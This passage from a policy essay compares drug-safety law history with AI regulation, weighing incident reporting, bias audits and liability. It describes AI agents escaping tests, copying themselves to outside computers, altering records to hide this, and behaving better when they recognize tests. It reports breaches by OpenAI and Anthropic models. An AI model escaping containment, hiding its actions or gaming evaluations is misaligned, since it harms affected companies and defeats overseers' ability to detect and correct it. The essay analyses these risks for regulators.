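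That law mattered when a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States. The following year Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling them. Senator Estes Kefauver had been struggling to pass a bill on drug prices, which became this much stronger safety law after the disaster.

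Kelsey's refusal is good evidence that an institution created after one disaster can prevent a different one. But in both cases Congress strengthened the law only after a disaster, and in 1962 it could learn from harm that had mostly happened in other countries. Human extinction would leave no one to learn from it and change the law.

### Three tools in two cases

The same three tools would work very differently if hiring software unfairly rejected Black applicants than if an AI agent escaped from a test and copied itself to outside computers.

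Incident reporting may work better for an AI agent's escape than for discrimination. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, so nobody may notice discrimination until someone compares thousands of decisions. An escape is a single event that a company can find in its records, unless the agent has altered them. But the company still has to report it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports.

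Bias audits work for discrimination because they compare how often each group is selected. If the software advances 30% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign. An escape might be too rare for such a test to catch. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without escaping, an auditor can be 95% confident only that its escape rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An agent doing a million tasks a day could still escape almost 300 times a day. It could also behave better during tests if it recognizes them. The auditor's legal right to inspect the system would be useful for both discrimination and escapes, but the audit would have to change for escapes.

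Liability lets rejected applicants seek compensation if they can prove what the software did. It could also make a developer pay for a break-in by its AI agent, which would give the company a reason to prevent another. But the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters, because the damages would be far more than a developer could pay, and after extinction nobody could sue. At the official US value of a life, a million deaths would cost $14.2 trillion.

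### When early laws are not enough

A narrow law can also satisfy the demand for action and end the push for broader rules. Congress took 32 years to replace the 1906 drug law, though the law may not have caused the delay. The AI Act is only weak evidence against this worry, because lawmakers broadened it while it was still a bill, and nobody yet knows whether they would broaden a narrow law already in force. California is a little more encouraging, since it regulated both companion chatbots and frontier models in 2025.

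Learning from harm also fails if the first failure is irreversible. A decisive catastrophe might give no warning, although an accumulative one would probably give many. The 1938 drug law offers a partial answer because it required evidence about every new drug, including those that had not yet hurt anyone. Governments could require similar evidence before a company releases a frontier model. But a drug trial mostly endangers the people who take the drug, whereas Anthropic's models broke into real companies during Anthropic's own tests. Some safeguards would therefore have to be in place before testing begins.
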